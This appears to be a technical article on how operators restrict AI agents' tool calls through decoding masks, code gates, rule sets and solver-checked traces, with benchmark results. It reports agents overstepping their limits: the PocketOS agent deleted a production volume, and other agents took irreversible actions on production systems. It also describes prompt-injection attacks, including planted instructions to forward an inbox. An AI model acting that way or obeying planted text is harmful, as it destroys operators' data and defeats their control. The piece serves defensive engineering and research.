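Safety instructions existed in the PocketOS case, according to the founder. Ji and colleagues write that the agent was reportedly working on a task for the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, and that nothing in its instruction enforced that boundary. It is unclear from these accounts how directly the agent disobeyed a rule. Ji and colleagues also list agents from Replit, Google, Anthropic and others that have taken irreversible actions outside their boundaries on production systems.

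A single deletion against an instruction shows that the instruction wasn't a hard constraint. It doesn't show how often agents break instructions, because nobody reports the runs in which an agent followed them. Masking a deletion tool wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS agent's web request, but a check on outgoing requests, or a credential without permission to delete, would have covered that route.

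### Removing the tool from the input

An agent's input normally includes a definition of each tool, with its name, purpose and arguments. If the operator leaves out the definition of `delete_volume`, the model has little reason to call it. Salesforce's *AvailableWhenFiltering* describes a version of this for customer-service agents. Developers attach a condition to an action, and the software hides the action from the model whenever the condition is false. In its example, the agent can delete a support ticket only for an administrator and can assign a ticket only while its status is "New". When an ordinary user asks for a deletion, the agent replies that the action isn't available for that role and offers to assign, comment on or update the ticket instead.

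As this reply shows, removing a tool keeps the model's plans in line with what it can do, which is an advantage over masking. A shorter list of tools can also improve accuracy. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* suggests making fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn.

Removing `delete_volume` blocks every use of the tool, so it would stop the agent from deleting vol-23 as well as vol-17. Removal also changes only the prompt, so it is not a hard constraint unless the runtime drops the tool too. If the agent called `delete_volume` earlier in the run, that call is still in the input and the model can copy it. The copied call will run if the runtime still recognises the name.

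Manus's developers tried loading tools on demand and concluded that an agent shouldn't add or remove them partway through a task unless absolutely necessary. One reason Ji gives is cost. A model server can store its intermediate computations in a KV cache and reuse them if the next input begins with the same text. Tool definitions are usually near the beginning, so changing them invalidates the cache for everything that follows.

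In 2025, a million input tokens for Claude Sonnet cost $0.30 if they were cached and $3 if they weren't. At those prices, one change to the tool list would raise the cost of reading a 50,000-token input from 1.5 cents to 15. An agent that changed the list before each of 50 calls would pay the higher price every time. Input makes up most of the bill for such agents. Manus, for example, processes about 100 tokens of input for each token it generates.

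The other reason is that, after a removal, earlier calls in the input refer to tools that the input no longer defines. Ji reports that this confuses the model and, without constrained decoding, often leads to malformed calls or made-up actions.

Manus therefore leaves every definition in place and masks tool names during decoding. A state machine determines which tools are available at each stage. Related tools share a prefix, such as `browser_` for web browsing and `shell_` for the command line. These prefixes also permit a simpler method, prefilling, in which the software writes the start of the call, up to and including the prefix, and the model continues from there. Prefilling needs no access to logits, but it gives less control than a mask. It can force the choice of a browser tool, but it can't exclude deletion while allowing every other tool, and it places no limit on what the model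 writes after the prefix.

If the input still describes a masked tool, the model may plan a deletion, for example, and be diverted only when it reaches the call. A short note at the end of the input, listing the unavailable tools and the reasons, would reduce this mismatch without invalidating the cached text before it. The note is an instruction, so it can't enforce the restriction itself.

Operators can sometimes avoid the problem by redesigning the tool. OpenAI's guide recommends that code, rather than the model, fill in any argument the application already has. For example, a refund tool needs no order number if the user has already selected the order. Similarly, the operator could replace `delete_volume` with a tool that takes no volume name and deletes only volumes that its own code has just found to be free.

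### Checking the finished call

A gate is ordinary code that checks a finished tool call and blocks it if it breaks a rule. It works with any model, because the model never runs anything itself. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, for example, makes the customer's application responsible for running the call.

A gate checks the complete call after the parser has resolved how the model split a volume's name into tokens and whether it wrote a digit as a numeric code, so neither affects the check. The gate can query the storage platform for what has vol-17 attached at that moment, whereas a mask depends on information gathered before or during generation. The result of the query can still be out of date by the time the deletion happens, so some systems make a final check as they write the change.

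The difference between a mask and a gate grows when an action's argument contains a program. If the agent submits a Python script, a gate can first run it on a copy of the system and check which volumes it deletes. A mask would have to allow or block each token as the script is written, based only on the text and before any of it had run.

But a gate can't prevent the attempt. The refused call and an error message normally go back into the input, and the agent tries again. In Gumaan's measurements, small models were about 28 times as likely to repeat a failed call when the input contained two failures of it rather than one. Those failures were tool errors, but a gate's refusal leaves a similar record. The gate would block each repeat, so the direct harm is wasted time and tokens. A more capable model might instead look for another way to get the same effect, one that the gate doesn't cover.

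Refusals are also useful because they show the model that its plan conflicts with a rule and give the operator a logged attempt to investigate. A mask does neither unless someone adds that function, for example by recording the probability of the barred tokens before the mask removes them.

### What a mask adds to a gate

A mask adds protection only if the gate has faults, because a correct gate that checks every call already stops every forbidden one. If the mask and the gate each missed one forbidden call in 100, and their errors were independent, both would miss only one in 10,000. But an operator would probably compute both from the same rule set and the same list of attached volumes, and an error in that list would defeat both. The mask would then protect mainly against mistakes in the gate's own code, such as a fault in its parser.

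The mask may also save effort, though the evidence is thin. Gumaan's ban reduced the share of runs that ended in a loop from 29% to 12%, but the agent solved no more tasks and generated about as many tokens, 69 per run compared with 67. The test had no gate, so the agent encountered tool errors instead of refusals.

A stronger reason applies when the gate is a person. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests, according to a company figure that Ji and colleagues cite. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may also approve a request that should have been refused. Masking actions that a rule already forbids leaves the reviewer with fewer requests and more time for those that need judgement.

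An operator with time to build only one should build the gate rather than the mask. The gate uses more recent information and checks every call that passes through it, whichever model wrote it. A mask is worth adding when failed attempts are expensive or people have to review them.

### Who can apply each control

Anyone who writes the prompt can add an instruction or remove a tool, and whoever runs the tool calls can add a gate. A mask, however, requires control over decoding. Operators who host their own model can access the logits and attach an engine such as XGrammar. Customers of a hosted service depend on the settings the provider offers.

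Several of these settings rely on a schema, a machine-readable description of a tool's arguments and their types. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that restricts the model's token sampling to outputs that fit the schema, so the setting is a mask. OpenAI also has a strict setting, and it lets customers supply a grammar for a tool's input, which it enforces during sampling with the llguidance engine. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* documents modes that limit the model to a list of named functions.

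| Setting | What the provider promises |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: `strict` | The arguments follow the tool's schema |
| OpenAI: `allowed_tools` | The model can call only a chosen subset of the tools in the input |
| OpenAI: custom tool with a grammar | The tool's input matches a grammar or regular expression |
| Anthropic: `strict` | The arguments follow the schema, and the name belongs to a tool that the request provides |
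| Google Cloud: `ANY` with a list of allowed functions | The model must call a function, and only one on the list |
| Google Cloud: `VALIDATED` with the same kind of list | The model answers in ordinary language or calls a function on the list |

Like Manus, OpenAI's `allowed_tools` keeps the tool definitions in the input, so the cache remains valid. Neither OpenAI nor Google Cloud states how it enforces its list of permitted tools, so a customer can't tell whether the service gives a barred name zero probability during sampling or filters it out afterwards. Checking the name of each returned call takes a few lines of code and removes the uncertainty.

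Google Cloud's `ANY` mode carries a separate risk because it forces the model to call a tool. If the list for the operations agent contained only `restart_service` and `scale_service`, the agent would have to change a running service even when it had good reason to do nothing. The list should include a harmless option such as `ask_operator`.

Strict schemas enforce only format, which isn't enough to enforce the rule about volumes. Anthropic's example is a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers. Strict mode rules out the word "two" but can't ensure that 2 is the number the customer wanted. Likewise, a schema that accepts any text as a `volume_id` will accept vol-17.

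The operator can make the schema stricter by listing the permitted values. If the definition of `volume_id` allows only vol-23 and vol-170, strict mode produces the same restriction as the token-by-token mask described earlier, without access to logits. The list also shows the model which volumes are free.

This method works only while strict mode is on. If a customer leaves the setting out in OpenAI's newer Responses interface, the service tries to convert the schema to a strict form. If it can't, it falls back to best effort, and the list of volumes is then little more than an instruction. Setting `strict` to true is safer because the service then rejects an unsuitable schema. OpenAI also warns that strict mode is currently off when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn.

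Listing the volumes in the schema causes the cache loss that Manus avoided. The schema is part of the tool definition, near the start of the input, so each time a volume becomes free or comes into use, the operator has to change that text and loses the cached computation for everything after it. Operators who host the model can instead keep the list in the mask engine, outside the input, and update it before every call without invalidating the cache.

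## Where the rules behind a mask come from

The mask engine's list of free volumes combines facts about the storage platform with a decision that volumes in use must be kept. That decision belongs to the rule set, which states what actions the agent may take and under which conditions. The facts may change before every call, but the rule set may stay the same for months. The soundness proof guarantees that a finished call is in L, the set of allowed calls, but somebody has to decide what L contains, so a flawless engine can still enforce a bad rule set.

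A rule set can under-block, which means allowing actions that should be off limits, or over-block, which means barring actions the agent should be free to take. Suppose the operator bars the agent from deleting any volume attached to a running service. When the order database stops for ten minutes of maintenance, this rule under-blocks because it lets the agent delete the database's volume, vol-17. If the operator instead bars the deletion of any volume that a service has used in the past year, the rule protects vol-17 but may over-block. For example, the agent can't delete vol-23 if a retired service used it last month.

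Under-blocking is the more dangerous error here because a deleted volume may be impossible to recover. Over-blocking is also risky because the disk may fill up while the agent waits for a human, and an operator tired of blocked calls may switch the mask off.

### Allow-lists and deny-lists

An allow-list names the actions the agent may take and bars all others, while a deny-list names the barred actions and allows all others. The two could permit the same set of actions on a system that never changed. But if the system gains a new action that neither list names, an allow-list bars it and a deny-list allows it.

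Suppose the storage vendor adds a seventh tool, `purge_volumes`, which deletes every volume whose name matches a pattern. A deny-list written for `delete_volume` doesn't cover the new tool, so the agent can use it to delete vol-17. An allow-list blocks the tool until someone puts it on the list. It would also block a new `resize_volume` tool, which makes a full volume larger, even though that might be the best response to a disk-space alert.

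For actions that are hard to reverse, an allow-list is the better default because its errors tend to show up as complaints about blocked work rather than as outages. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this default in a gate that blocks any agent tool call that matches no rule. The default helps only if the entries are narrow, because an allow-list that includes a general-purpose tool, such as a command line or the kind of web request that deleted the PocketOS volume, allows everything that tool can do.

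### Interface descriptions

Deciding what a mask should allow takes the least judgement when a tool's developers have already published a machine-readable description of it, such as a schema. *Don't Fine-Tune, Decode* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented ToolDec, an early system that turns such descriptions into a finite automaton and uses it to mask tokens. The tools' names form a tree, and the end of each name leads to the part of the automaton for that tool's arguments. For each argument, one part accepts only the argument's name and another accepts only values of the right type. An optional argument has an extra transition that lets the model skip it.

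Without ToolDec, Mistral-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model of that period, made syntax errors more than 90% of the time with some unfamiliar tools and solved none of the tasks in one benchmark. ToolDec raised its accuracy to 52% and eliminated syntax errors in every model that Zhang and colleagues tested.

Maninger and colleagues also mask tokens, using regular expressions derived from the documentation of web services. They tested putting the documentation in the prompt instead. The share of correct requests rose by 113% on average when the model wrote the whole request, but fell by 3% when the address and request type were given. With the documentation in the prompt, models invented arguments less often but tended to add ones the task didn't need. Combining the documentation with the mask raised the share of correct requests by 332% and 111% in the two settings, although several models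 did worse than they had with neither.

A second set of tasks, drawn from public code on GitHub, covered 11 services whose descriptions could run to 76,000 lines or more. Turning those into a grammar by hand would be tedious, so automatic translation is an advantage. But a mask built only from an interface description allows some calls it should block, for the same reason that a strict schema alone can't protect vol-17. It can also block valid calls that use a new argument if the description is out of date.

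### Permissions and roles

Most companies already keep records of which accounts may do what. Software can look up the permissions of the agent's account, then either leave the tools it may not use out of the grammar or have a gate refuse calls to them. A role is a set of permissions for a kind of job, as in the Salesforce example where only an administrator could delete a support ticket.

Whoever assigned these permissions used judgement, but usually with people in mind. A storage administrator may have the right to delete any volume because the company expects administrators to check first. An agent with the same role gets the same right without the expectation that it will check, so the mask's typical error is to block too little. The credential in the PocketOS case was too permissive in this way.

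Progent sets narrower permissions than a role does. Each rule names a tool and can set conditions on its arguments. In one example from Shi and colleagues, an agent that summarises a user's emails may send workplace chat messages only to the recipient "alice". The operations agent could have a rule that allows `delete_volume` only if the `volume_id` is vol-23. Progent rejects forbidden calls after the model has written them, but a rule like this specifies which call texts are allowed, so an operator could also compile it into a mask.

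### Preconditions and live edits

A permission to delete vol-23 remains valid even after a colleague attaches vol-23 to a new service. To prevent the deletion in that case, an engineer can write a precondition, which is a test of the system's state that must pass before an action is allowed. For `delete_volume`, the test would check that the volume isn't attached to any service. Software runs the test on every volume and sends the mask engine the names of the volumes that pass.

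Writing preconditions takes more judgement because the engineer has to think of every fact that matters. A volume that no service has attached may still hold the only copy of last year's accounts, or it may be a spare that a service attaches only in an emergency. If the engineer forgets such a case, the mask under-blocks, meaning it allows actions it should block. MENTOR, a system that translates written manuals into logic, could save some of the work, but a manual can leave out the same cases.

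The opposite error, blocking a valid action, comes from a precondition that is usually right. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht (2020), in *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces*, trained agents to play text adventures. One of these games, Zork I, recognises 697 words and needs commands of up to five words, which gives about 1.64 × 10^14 combinations. To avoid searching all of these, the agent chose a sentence pattern, such as "put _ in _", and filled the blanks with objects. A mask limited these objects to those in the agent's record of the game so far, since a player can rarely use something they have never come across.

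Some games require an unseen object, so the software also let random objects through the mask with a set probability. This is an easy way to reduce over-blocking in a game, but it won't work for a safety mask, because one of the random objects might be vol-17.

Engineers can't foresee every temporary condition either. An operator may want to protect vol-23 for an afternoon while a colleague copies data from it. *LiveSpec* (Khandelwal, Biswas and Sheth, 2026) presents a system for such changes, such as a supervisor closing a warehouse corridor for maintenance. The operator adds, removes or switches a constraint in a web browser. The software turns each active constraint into a yes-or-no test on the current state and a possible action, and an action remains available only if it passes every test.

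LiveSpec has no language model. It masks whole actions, with one score per action, as in the strategy games described earlier. A trained program chooses among the unmasked actions. If the program keeps returning to the same state, a search algorithm takes over and uses the same mask. Applying an edit and taking the next step was fast enough, averaging 0.55 milliseconds over 75 trials.

Adding a constraint can only shrink the set of available actions, so the typical error is blocking too much. Khandelwal and colleagues tested a system on nine scenarios across a warehouse and two puzzle games. It solved all six that had no constraints or only required a detour, but none of the three with the hardest constraints. In the warehouse, it took 200 steps under the hardest constraints without completing the delivery. Removing a constraint risks blocking too little. If an operator lifts the protection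 on vol-23 before the copy is finished, the agent could delete it.

### Rules mined from demonstrations

Software can also infer rules from records of people or agents at work. *OntoGuard* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) started with expert demonstrations of 30 kinds of task in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. In one task, the agent has to wait for plants to flower before it opens a beehive so the bees can pollinate them.

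A language model first converts each logged step into a standard form, so that different wordings of the same action match. The software then looks for actions that often come shortly before another action. To test whether action β is a prerequisite for action α, it examines the five steps before each occurrence of α and computes

$$D(\beta, \alpha) = \frac{\text{number of times } \beta \text{ appears in those steps}}{\text{total number of those steps}}$$

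If the result exceeds a threshold, β becomes a prerequisite for α. Actions that mostly occur at the start of tasks are exempt from strict prerequisites so the agent can still explore.

A second group of rules comes from comparing the state of the simulation before and after each action. These rules cover what an agent can do with an object, what an action causes and how things such as plants develop. If the demonstrations contain no information about an object, a language model searches ConceptNet, a public database of common knowledge, for relevant facts.

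OntoGuard checks each finished action against both groups of rules. If the action fails, OntoGuard sends the agent an explanation and requests another action. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it scored between 79 and 100 out of 100 on the four tasks about matter. ReAct, a common agent design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, scored between 4 and 14. DGAP, an agent that uses a trained model to score possible actions, scored between 74 and 100. On one electricity task, OntoGuard scored 89, while an agent that learns from written reflections on its failures scored 100.

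The typical error in mined rules is treating a habit as a requirement. If the company's engineers always restart a monitoring service before they delete a volume, the software may bar the agent from deleting anything until it has restarted that service. The formula makes this error more likely because it gives the same score, 0.2, to an action that appears once in every five-step window and to one that appears twice in half of the windows and never in the other half. The second action can't be a strict prerequisite, because the experts often did without it in those five steps. Mined rules can also block too little, because mining misses prerequisites that experts complete more than five steps earlier and reveals little about mistakes that experts never make.

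### Rules learned from the agent's own failures

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses failed runs to find the mistakes an agent makes. In some ScienceWorld tasks, the agent has to select a thermometer before the object it will measure, and selecting the object first can end the task immediately. After such failures, a language model receives records of failed and successful runs and proposes a rule.

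The model doesn't write code. It fills in a form based on one of six rule types, such as "A must happen once before B" or "do not repeat an action that changed nothing", and fixed software turns the form into a check. Before anyone uses the check, the software replays it over logged runs. The check has to meet three conditions:

- It blocks at least one action in 30% or more of the failed runs.
- It blocks no more than 15% of the actions that changed something, counting successful runs and the better failed ones.
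- It blocks no more than 10% of the actions in successful runs.

If a proposed rule fails, the model receives examples of what the rule wrongly blocked or missed and can try again, for up to three rounds. The model also needs evidence from successful runs. In an early experiment on WebShop, a simulated online shop, a model given only failures proposed a rule that wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful runs.

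MetaAct doesn't mask tokens either. If the simulation offers a fixed list of actions, MetaAct removes the barred ones before the agent chooses. If the agent writes its actions freely, MetaAct checks each finished action and, if it is barred, rejects it and returns a message. To compare this with instructing the agent, Zhao and colleagues used the same failures to write lessons for the prompt. The table gives the share of runs with at least one violation.

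| Version of the agent | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 70% | 40% |
| Rule in the prompt | 70% | 39% |
| Rule as a check | 0% | 1% |

With the check, scores rose by about 10 points in ScienceWorld and 8 in WebShop. The 0% figure covers only violations of the selection rule. In a separate test in the same paper, the full system had a violation rate of 16.7% in ScienceWorld. The paper does not explain the difference.

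*MetaAct* also compares learned rules with hand-written ones. In ScienceWorld, agents with learned rules scored 0.67 points higher on average over three repeats, but the interval ran from 12.8 points lower to 14.1 points higher, so it's unclear which is better. For the selection rule, the learned checks never blocked an action the hand-written ones allowed, but missed about 19% of the actions the hand-written ones blocked. The system also produced no rule for 20 of the 30 task types. Its typical error, at least after replay testing, is therefore to block too little.

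The same team ran OntoGuard with a different language model, and it scored 34 points in ScienceWorld, below the 44 of a simple agent with no guard. A rival ran this test in a different set-up, so it doesn't refute the original results, but it suggests that the benefit of mined rules may depend heavily on the model and on how the rest of the agent works.

Learning rules from failures is risky on a live system, because the operations agent might delete vol-17 before it learns not to. The failures should come from a test copy of the system or from logs of refused calls.

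### Rules chosen for each task

The rules so far apply to many tasks, but a good rule set can depend on the request. If the user asks for a report on disk space, the agent has no reason to delete anything, so a rule set for that task could bar every deletion. Nobody can write such rules in advance for every request, so several systems have a language model choose them.

The main reason is prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDA, which masks tokens in diffusion language models. At each round of filling in the text, CoDA finds the parts of the draft that name a tool or give a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment, and suppresses the scores of tokens that don't fit any allowed value. A tree of complete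 allowed values prevents the model from combining half of one name with half of another.

The rules consist of a list of allowed tools and the types of constraint to apply. The model that selects them receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools and constraints, but no emails, web pages or other tool results. For a request to refund a payment to a particular bank account, Claude Opus 5 allowed only the tools that list recent transactions and send money, and switched on a constraint that limits payments to the account in the request. The rules then stay fixed until the task ends, so text planted in a tool result can't change them.

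Cardei and colleagues compared these rules with an ideal set, which a model drafted and people revised over several rounds. They tested both on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and personal tasks with planted instructions. The attacker could try up to 100 versions of the planted text in each scenario and improve them by watching how the agent behaved. Each cell of the table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by the share of user tasks the agent completed. The ranges cover rules from three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

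| Type of task | No rules | Ideal rules | Model-selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 78% / 54% | 0% / 44% | 9–12.5% / 51–55% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 95% / 63% | 0% / 67% | 0% / 48–52% |
| Travel | 74% / 25% | 0% / 69% | 0% / 60–66% |
| Workspace (email, files and calendar) | 29% / 50% | 0% / 52% | 0% / 46–54% |

The mask worked the same way in the last two columns, so the differences between them come from the rules. In Banking, the models' rules let some attacks through. In Slack, they stopped every attack but blocked too much, and the agent completed far fewer tasks than with the ideal rules. Even with the ideal rules, the agent completed fewer tasks in Banking than it did with no rules.

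These results are for DiffusionGemma, the stronger of two diffusion models. With the other, LLaDA-2 Mini, the ideal rules again stopped every attack, but rules from two of the three models also let through 3.7% of attacks in Slack. The results for the ideal rules are an upper bound because the researchers used test results to refine some of those rules during development.

Sometimes the software can't work out which values an argument may take, for instance because the account number is in a file the agent hasn't read yet. CoDA then leaves the argument unconstrained in Banking and Slack, but in Travel and Workspace it withholds the action until the values are known. The operations agent needs its mask to withhold the action too. If the query for free volumes fails, the mask should bar all deletions, since an unconstrained `volume_id` could be vol-17.

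Fixed rules can be too narrow for a task that develops as the agent works. Progent therefore lets a model revise its rules after each tool result. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list calls for sending a summary of recent emails as a chat message, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading emails and sending messages. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model might propose adding the forwarding tool too.

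Before Progent applies a revision to its rules, a solver (a program that settles logical questions) checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones barred. If so, the revision needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of revisions needed approval.

### Can a model be trusted to write the rules?

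An operator adds a mask because a language model may not follow a rule every time. The objection to having another language model write the rules is that this only moves the unreliability to that model, whose errors can cause the mask to allow a forbidden action.

The guarantee holds, but no guarantee about the mask can make up for a missing rule. The Banking results show this happening with three recent models. An error in a rule set can also do more damage than a single lapse in following an instruction, because the error applies to every call until someone corrects it.

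Shifting the unreliability to the model that selects the rules can still reduce it. In CoDA, that model never sees the planted text and chooses the rules once per task, so an attacker has no chance to persuade it. Even with imperfect rules, the attack success rate in Banking fell from 78% to at most 12.5%.

The other reply is that people can review and test rules before the agent acts on them, which they can't do with a choice the model makes in the middle of a call. *MetaAct* has the best evidence for testing. On held-out runs, rules that passed the replay test had a harmful blocking rate of 6.5%, compared with 23.1% for those that failed it.

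However, replay is better at finding over-blocking than under-blocking, because logs of successful work show when a rule blocks too much but don't include dangerous actions that no agent has tried. Finding missing rules takes deliberate attacks, and weak attacks can make the rules look safer than they are. When Cardei and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard planted texts instead of ones that adapted to the defence, attacks against model-selected rules in Banking succeeded only 1.3% to 1.5% of the time.

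Human review is hard to combine with rules for each task. The models took about five to nine seconds to select a rule set, and a careful reader would need much longer for every request. Reviewers who approve nearly every permission request, as Claude Code's users do, might not read the rules carefully either. Progent reduces the burden by requiring human review only for revisions that allow something new. But the solver has no earlier version to compare the first rule set with, so if the model makes that set too broad, the later checks won't reveal it.

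*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises a version of Progent with manually written rules on similar grounds. Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and people make mistakes in writing them too. The paper also warns that planted text could lead an update to loosen the rules. The solver deals with this as long as somebody refuses bad requests, but Progent has a setting that approves every expansion automatically, which removes the protection.

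The most reliable arrangement is to let a model's rules only narrow what a set of permanent rules allows. Progent supports permanent rules that apply to every task, and an operator can require each call to satisfy both these and the rules for the current task. People can write the permanent rules carefully, test them and reserve them for the actions that matter most. For the operations agent, the permanent rule would bar the deletion of any volume in use, and a model might add a rule that limits deletions for the current request to vol-23. If the model wrongly included vol-170, the agent could delete a free volume that nobody had asked it to delete. If it wrongly included vol-17, the permanent rule would still bar the deletion, provided that the software had a record of the volume being attached to the order database.

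## Masks for rules about order, arguments and records

The rule about volumes in use depends on one argument and one fact about the storage platform. Many workplace rules also depend on what the agent did earlier in the run. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on such rules. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a simulated company's database. The scorer compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in.

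The retail version's policy requires the agent to look up the customer's identity, by email address or by name and zip code, before it does anything else. It also allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card.

A fixed list of tool names can't express either rule. If the list includes `get_order_details`, the agent can open an order before it knows who is asking, but without that tool it can help almost no one. The software could add the tool once the customer has been identified, much as Manus makes tools available by stage, but the agent could then open someone else's order for that customer. Whether the call is allowed depends on the trace (the record of tool calls and results so far), the order number in the call, and who owns that order in the database. The refund rule depends on two arguments, the order and the payment method, and on the stored record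 that connects them.

### A language for rules about the trace

Kamath and colleagues built the Agent-C system to enforce such rules. It keeps a trace that records each call's tool, arguments and output, along with selected facts about the tools' state just before the call. Operators write rules about the trace using five predicates, which the table illustrates for the operations agent.

| Predicate | What the trace must satisfy | Example |
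|---|---|---|
| `Forall` | Every call to a tool meets a condition | The agent never scales the order database to zero copies |
| `Exists` | At least one call meets a condition | The agent lists the services at some point |
| `Before` | If A happens, B happened earlier | The agent asks the operator about a volume before deleting it |
| `After` | If A happens, B happens later | If the agent scales a service to zero, it later scales that service up again |
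| `Seq` | A happens, and B happens later | The agent lists the services and later asks a question |

Operators can join these predicates with "and", "or" and "not". A rule can compare arguments, use the outputs of earlier calls and read stored records through functions that the tools' developers supply. For the refund rule, one function takes an order number and a payment method and returns whether the customer paid for that order with that method.

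`Before` has a precise meaning in logic. With P for the later tool, P′ for the earlier one, and φ₁ and φ₂ for the conditions on them, it requires

$$\forall t:\ \big(\text{tool}_t = P \wedge \varphi_1\big) \Rightarrow \exists t' < t:\ \big(\text{tool}_{t'} = P' \wedge \varphi_2\big)$$

In the identity rule, P is `get_order_details` and P′ is the lookup. The condition φ₂ holds when the lookup found a user, that user owns the order, and the order exists.

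In one test, a customer asked to return a laptop from a stranger's order. An agent under AgentSpec, a rival system, identified the customer correctly but then tried to open the order without checking whose it was. Agent-C rejected the same call because of the ownership condition.

Even a short rule can omit part of the policy it encodes. The refund rule that Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", but the policy requires a gift card that already exists. A made-up card number would pass this check, although the refund tool might reject it.

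### From a rule to a question for a solver

Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into first-order logic and passes them to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. With Ψ for the rules and τ for the trace with the proposed call added, Z3 checks whether

$$\tau \wedge \Psi$$

is satisfiable. It is satisfiable if there is at least one way to continue the trace that obeys every rule, so this is the prefix rule applied to whole calls instead of characters.

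Suppose the `After` rule in the table applies and the operations agent scales a reporting service to zero copies. The trace doesn't satisfy the rule yet, but it would if the agent scaled the service up again, so the solver accepts the call. If the agent then tries to finish, the software adds an end marker. No call can follow the marker, so the solver reports that no continuation can satisfy the rule.

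If the trace had to comply with the rules no matter what the agent did next, the solver would reject almost everything, because the agent could always break a rule later.

### Checking the call while the model writes it

When Agent-C has access to the model's token probabilities, it produces a call in these steps:

1. The model writes a tool's name.
2. The model writes the arguments one at a time. If a value has the wrong type, the software deletes that argument and the model writes it again.
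3. Once the required arguments are complete, the software reads the stored records that the rules refer to and provisionally adds the call to the trace.
4. The solver checks the rules against this trace. If they can still hold, the runtime receives the call.
5. If they can't, the software deletes the call's tokens back to the tool's name, and the model tries again with a penalty against repeating the same violation.
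6. After a set number of failed attempts, the software adds an error message to the model's input.

Under greedy decoding, the model would write the same call again without the penalty.

Agent-C masks tokens that break the format of a tool call, but the format accepts any text as a tool's name, so the model can write a complete forbidden call. The guarantee comes from a solver that checks the completed call during decoding, before the runtime receives it, rather than from a mask computed in advance. Kamath and colleagues write that Agent-C can also check partial calls, but their published algorithm runs the solver only when the arguments are complete.

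Backtracking leaves no failed call in the input for the model to copy, whereas an ordinary gate's refusal does. Gumaan measured this copying problem.

Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities of all tokens, so Agent-C can't backtrack in their models. Instead, it resamples: it waits for the complete call, checks it in the same way and, if it fails, discards it and submits the whole input again. The rules hold either way, but resampling takes more computation. In tests of both methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model, resampling raised the average output per use of the model from 359 to 600 tokens on retail tasks and from 415 to 899 on airline tasks. It also lowered the share of tasks completed from 42.1% to 36.5% in retail and from 39.3% to 36.7% in airline.

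Enforcement takes time even with backtracking. With the larger Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without enforcement.

### What the soundness theorem covers

The soundness theorem is that a trace that complies with the rules still complies after any tool call Agent-C returns is added to it. The proof follows the algorithm, which returns a call only after the solver accepts it. The only exception is the error message, which is technically a call to a harmless tool that no rule mentions. The tool's output arrives later but can't make the trace break a rule, because rules may refer only to the outputs of earlier calls.

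A second theorem extends the result to complete runs, but only to those that end normally. If the agent stops while the reporting service is still at zero copies, Agent-C ends the run and marks it as an error without scaling the service up. An `After` rule can therefore detect unfinished work but can't make the agent do it.

The guarantee also depends on what Agent-C reads from the tools. Kamath and colleagues assume that the tools' state is consistent everywhere and that no other process changes it, which may not be true on a live system.

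### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. To each set they added 17 adversarial scenarios in which the customer tries to do something the policy forbids, such as cancel a stranger's flight. They ran every experiment three times and compared Agent-C with two other systems set up to reject calls that broke the policy. AgentSpec checks calls against hand-written rules in its own rule language, while DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge each call against the written policy.

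Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. Utility is the share in which it also completed the task. Harm is the share of adversarial scenarios in which it broke the policy and did what the customer wanted. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-32B.

| System | Retail: conformance / utility | Airline: conformance / utility | Harm: retail / airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 37.7 / 25.5 | 35.3 / 17.3 | 13.7 / 5.9 |
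| DynaGuard | 77.1 / 9.6 | 69.4 / 17.0 | 19.6 / 0 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1 / 37.4 | 79.3 / 38.7 | 2.0 / 0 |
| Agent-C | 100 / 53.3 | 100 / 35.8 | 0 / 0 |

Stronger models broke fewer rules without Agent-C, at least with honest customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025, conformed in 93% of ordinary retail tasks. In the adversarial retail scenarios, its conformance fell to 24% and its harm rate was 29%. In one scenario, it tried to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account, although the prompt included a rule against this. Agent-C raised conformance to 100% and lowered harm to zero for both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. It also raised their utility by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points.

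The utility figures count a task only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. An agent without enforcement may have completed many tasks beyond the 25.5% counted, but broken a rule in each. Enforcement can therefore raise utility just by preventing violations in tasks the agent would have completed anyway.

In the airline version, AgentSpec had higher utility than Agent-C, 38.7% compared with 35.8%, a difference of between one and two of the 50 tasks. Neither figure is a good measure of how useful the agent was. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because many are scored as correct if the database stays the same. Such an agent also breaks no rules. Part of the rise from 17.3% to 35.8% with Agent-C may therefore come from blocked calls that left the database unchanged.

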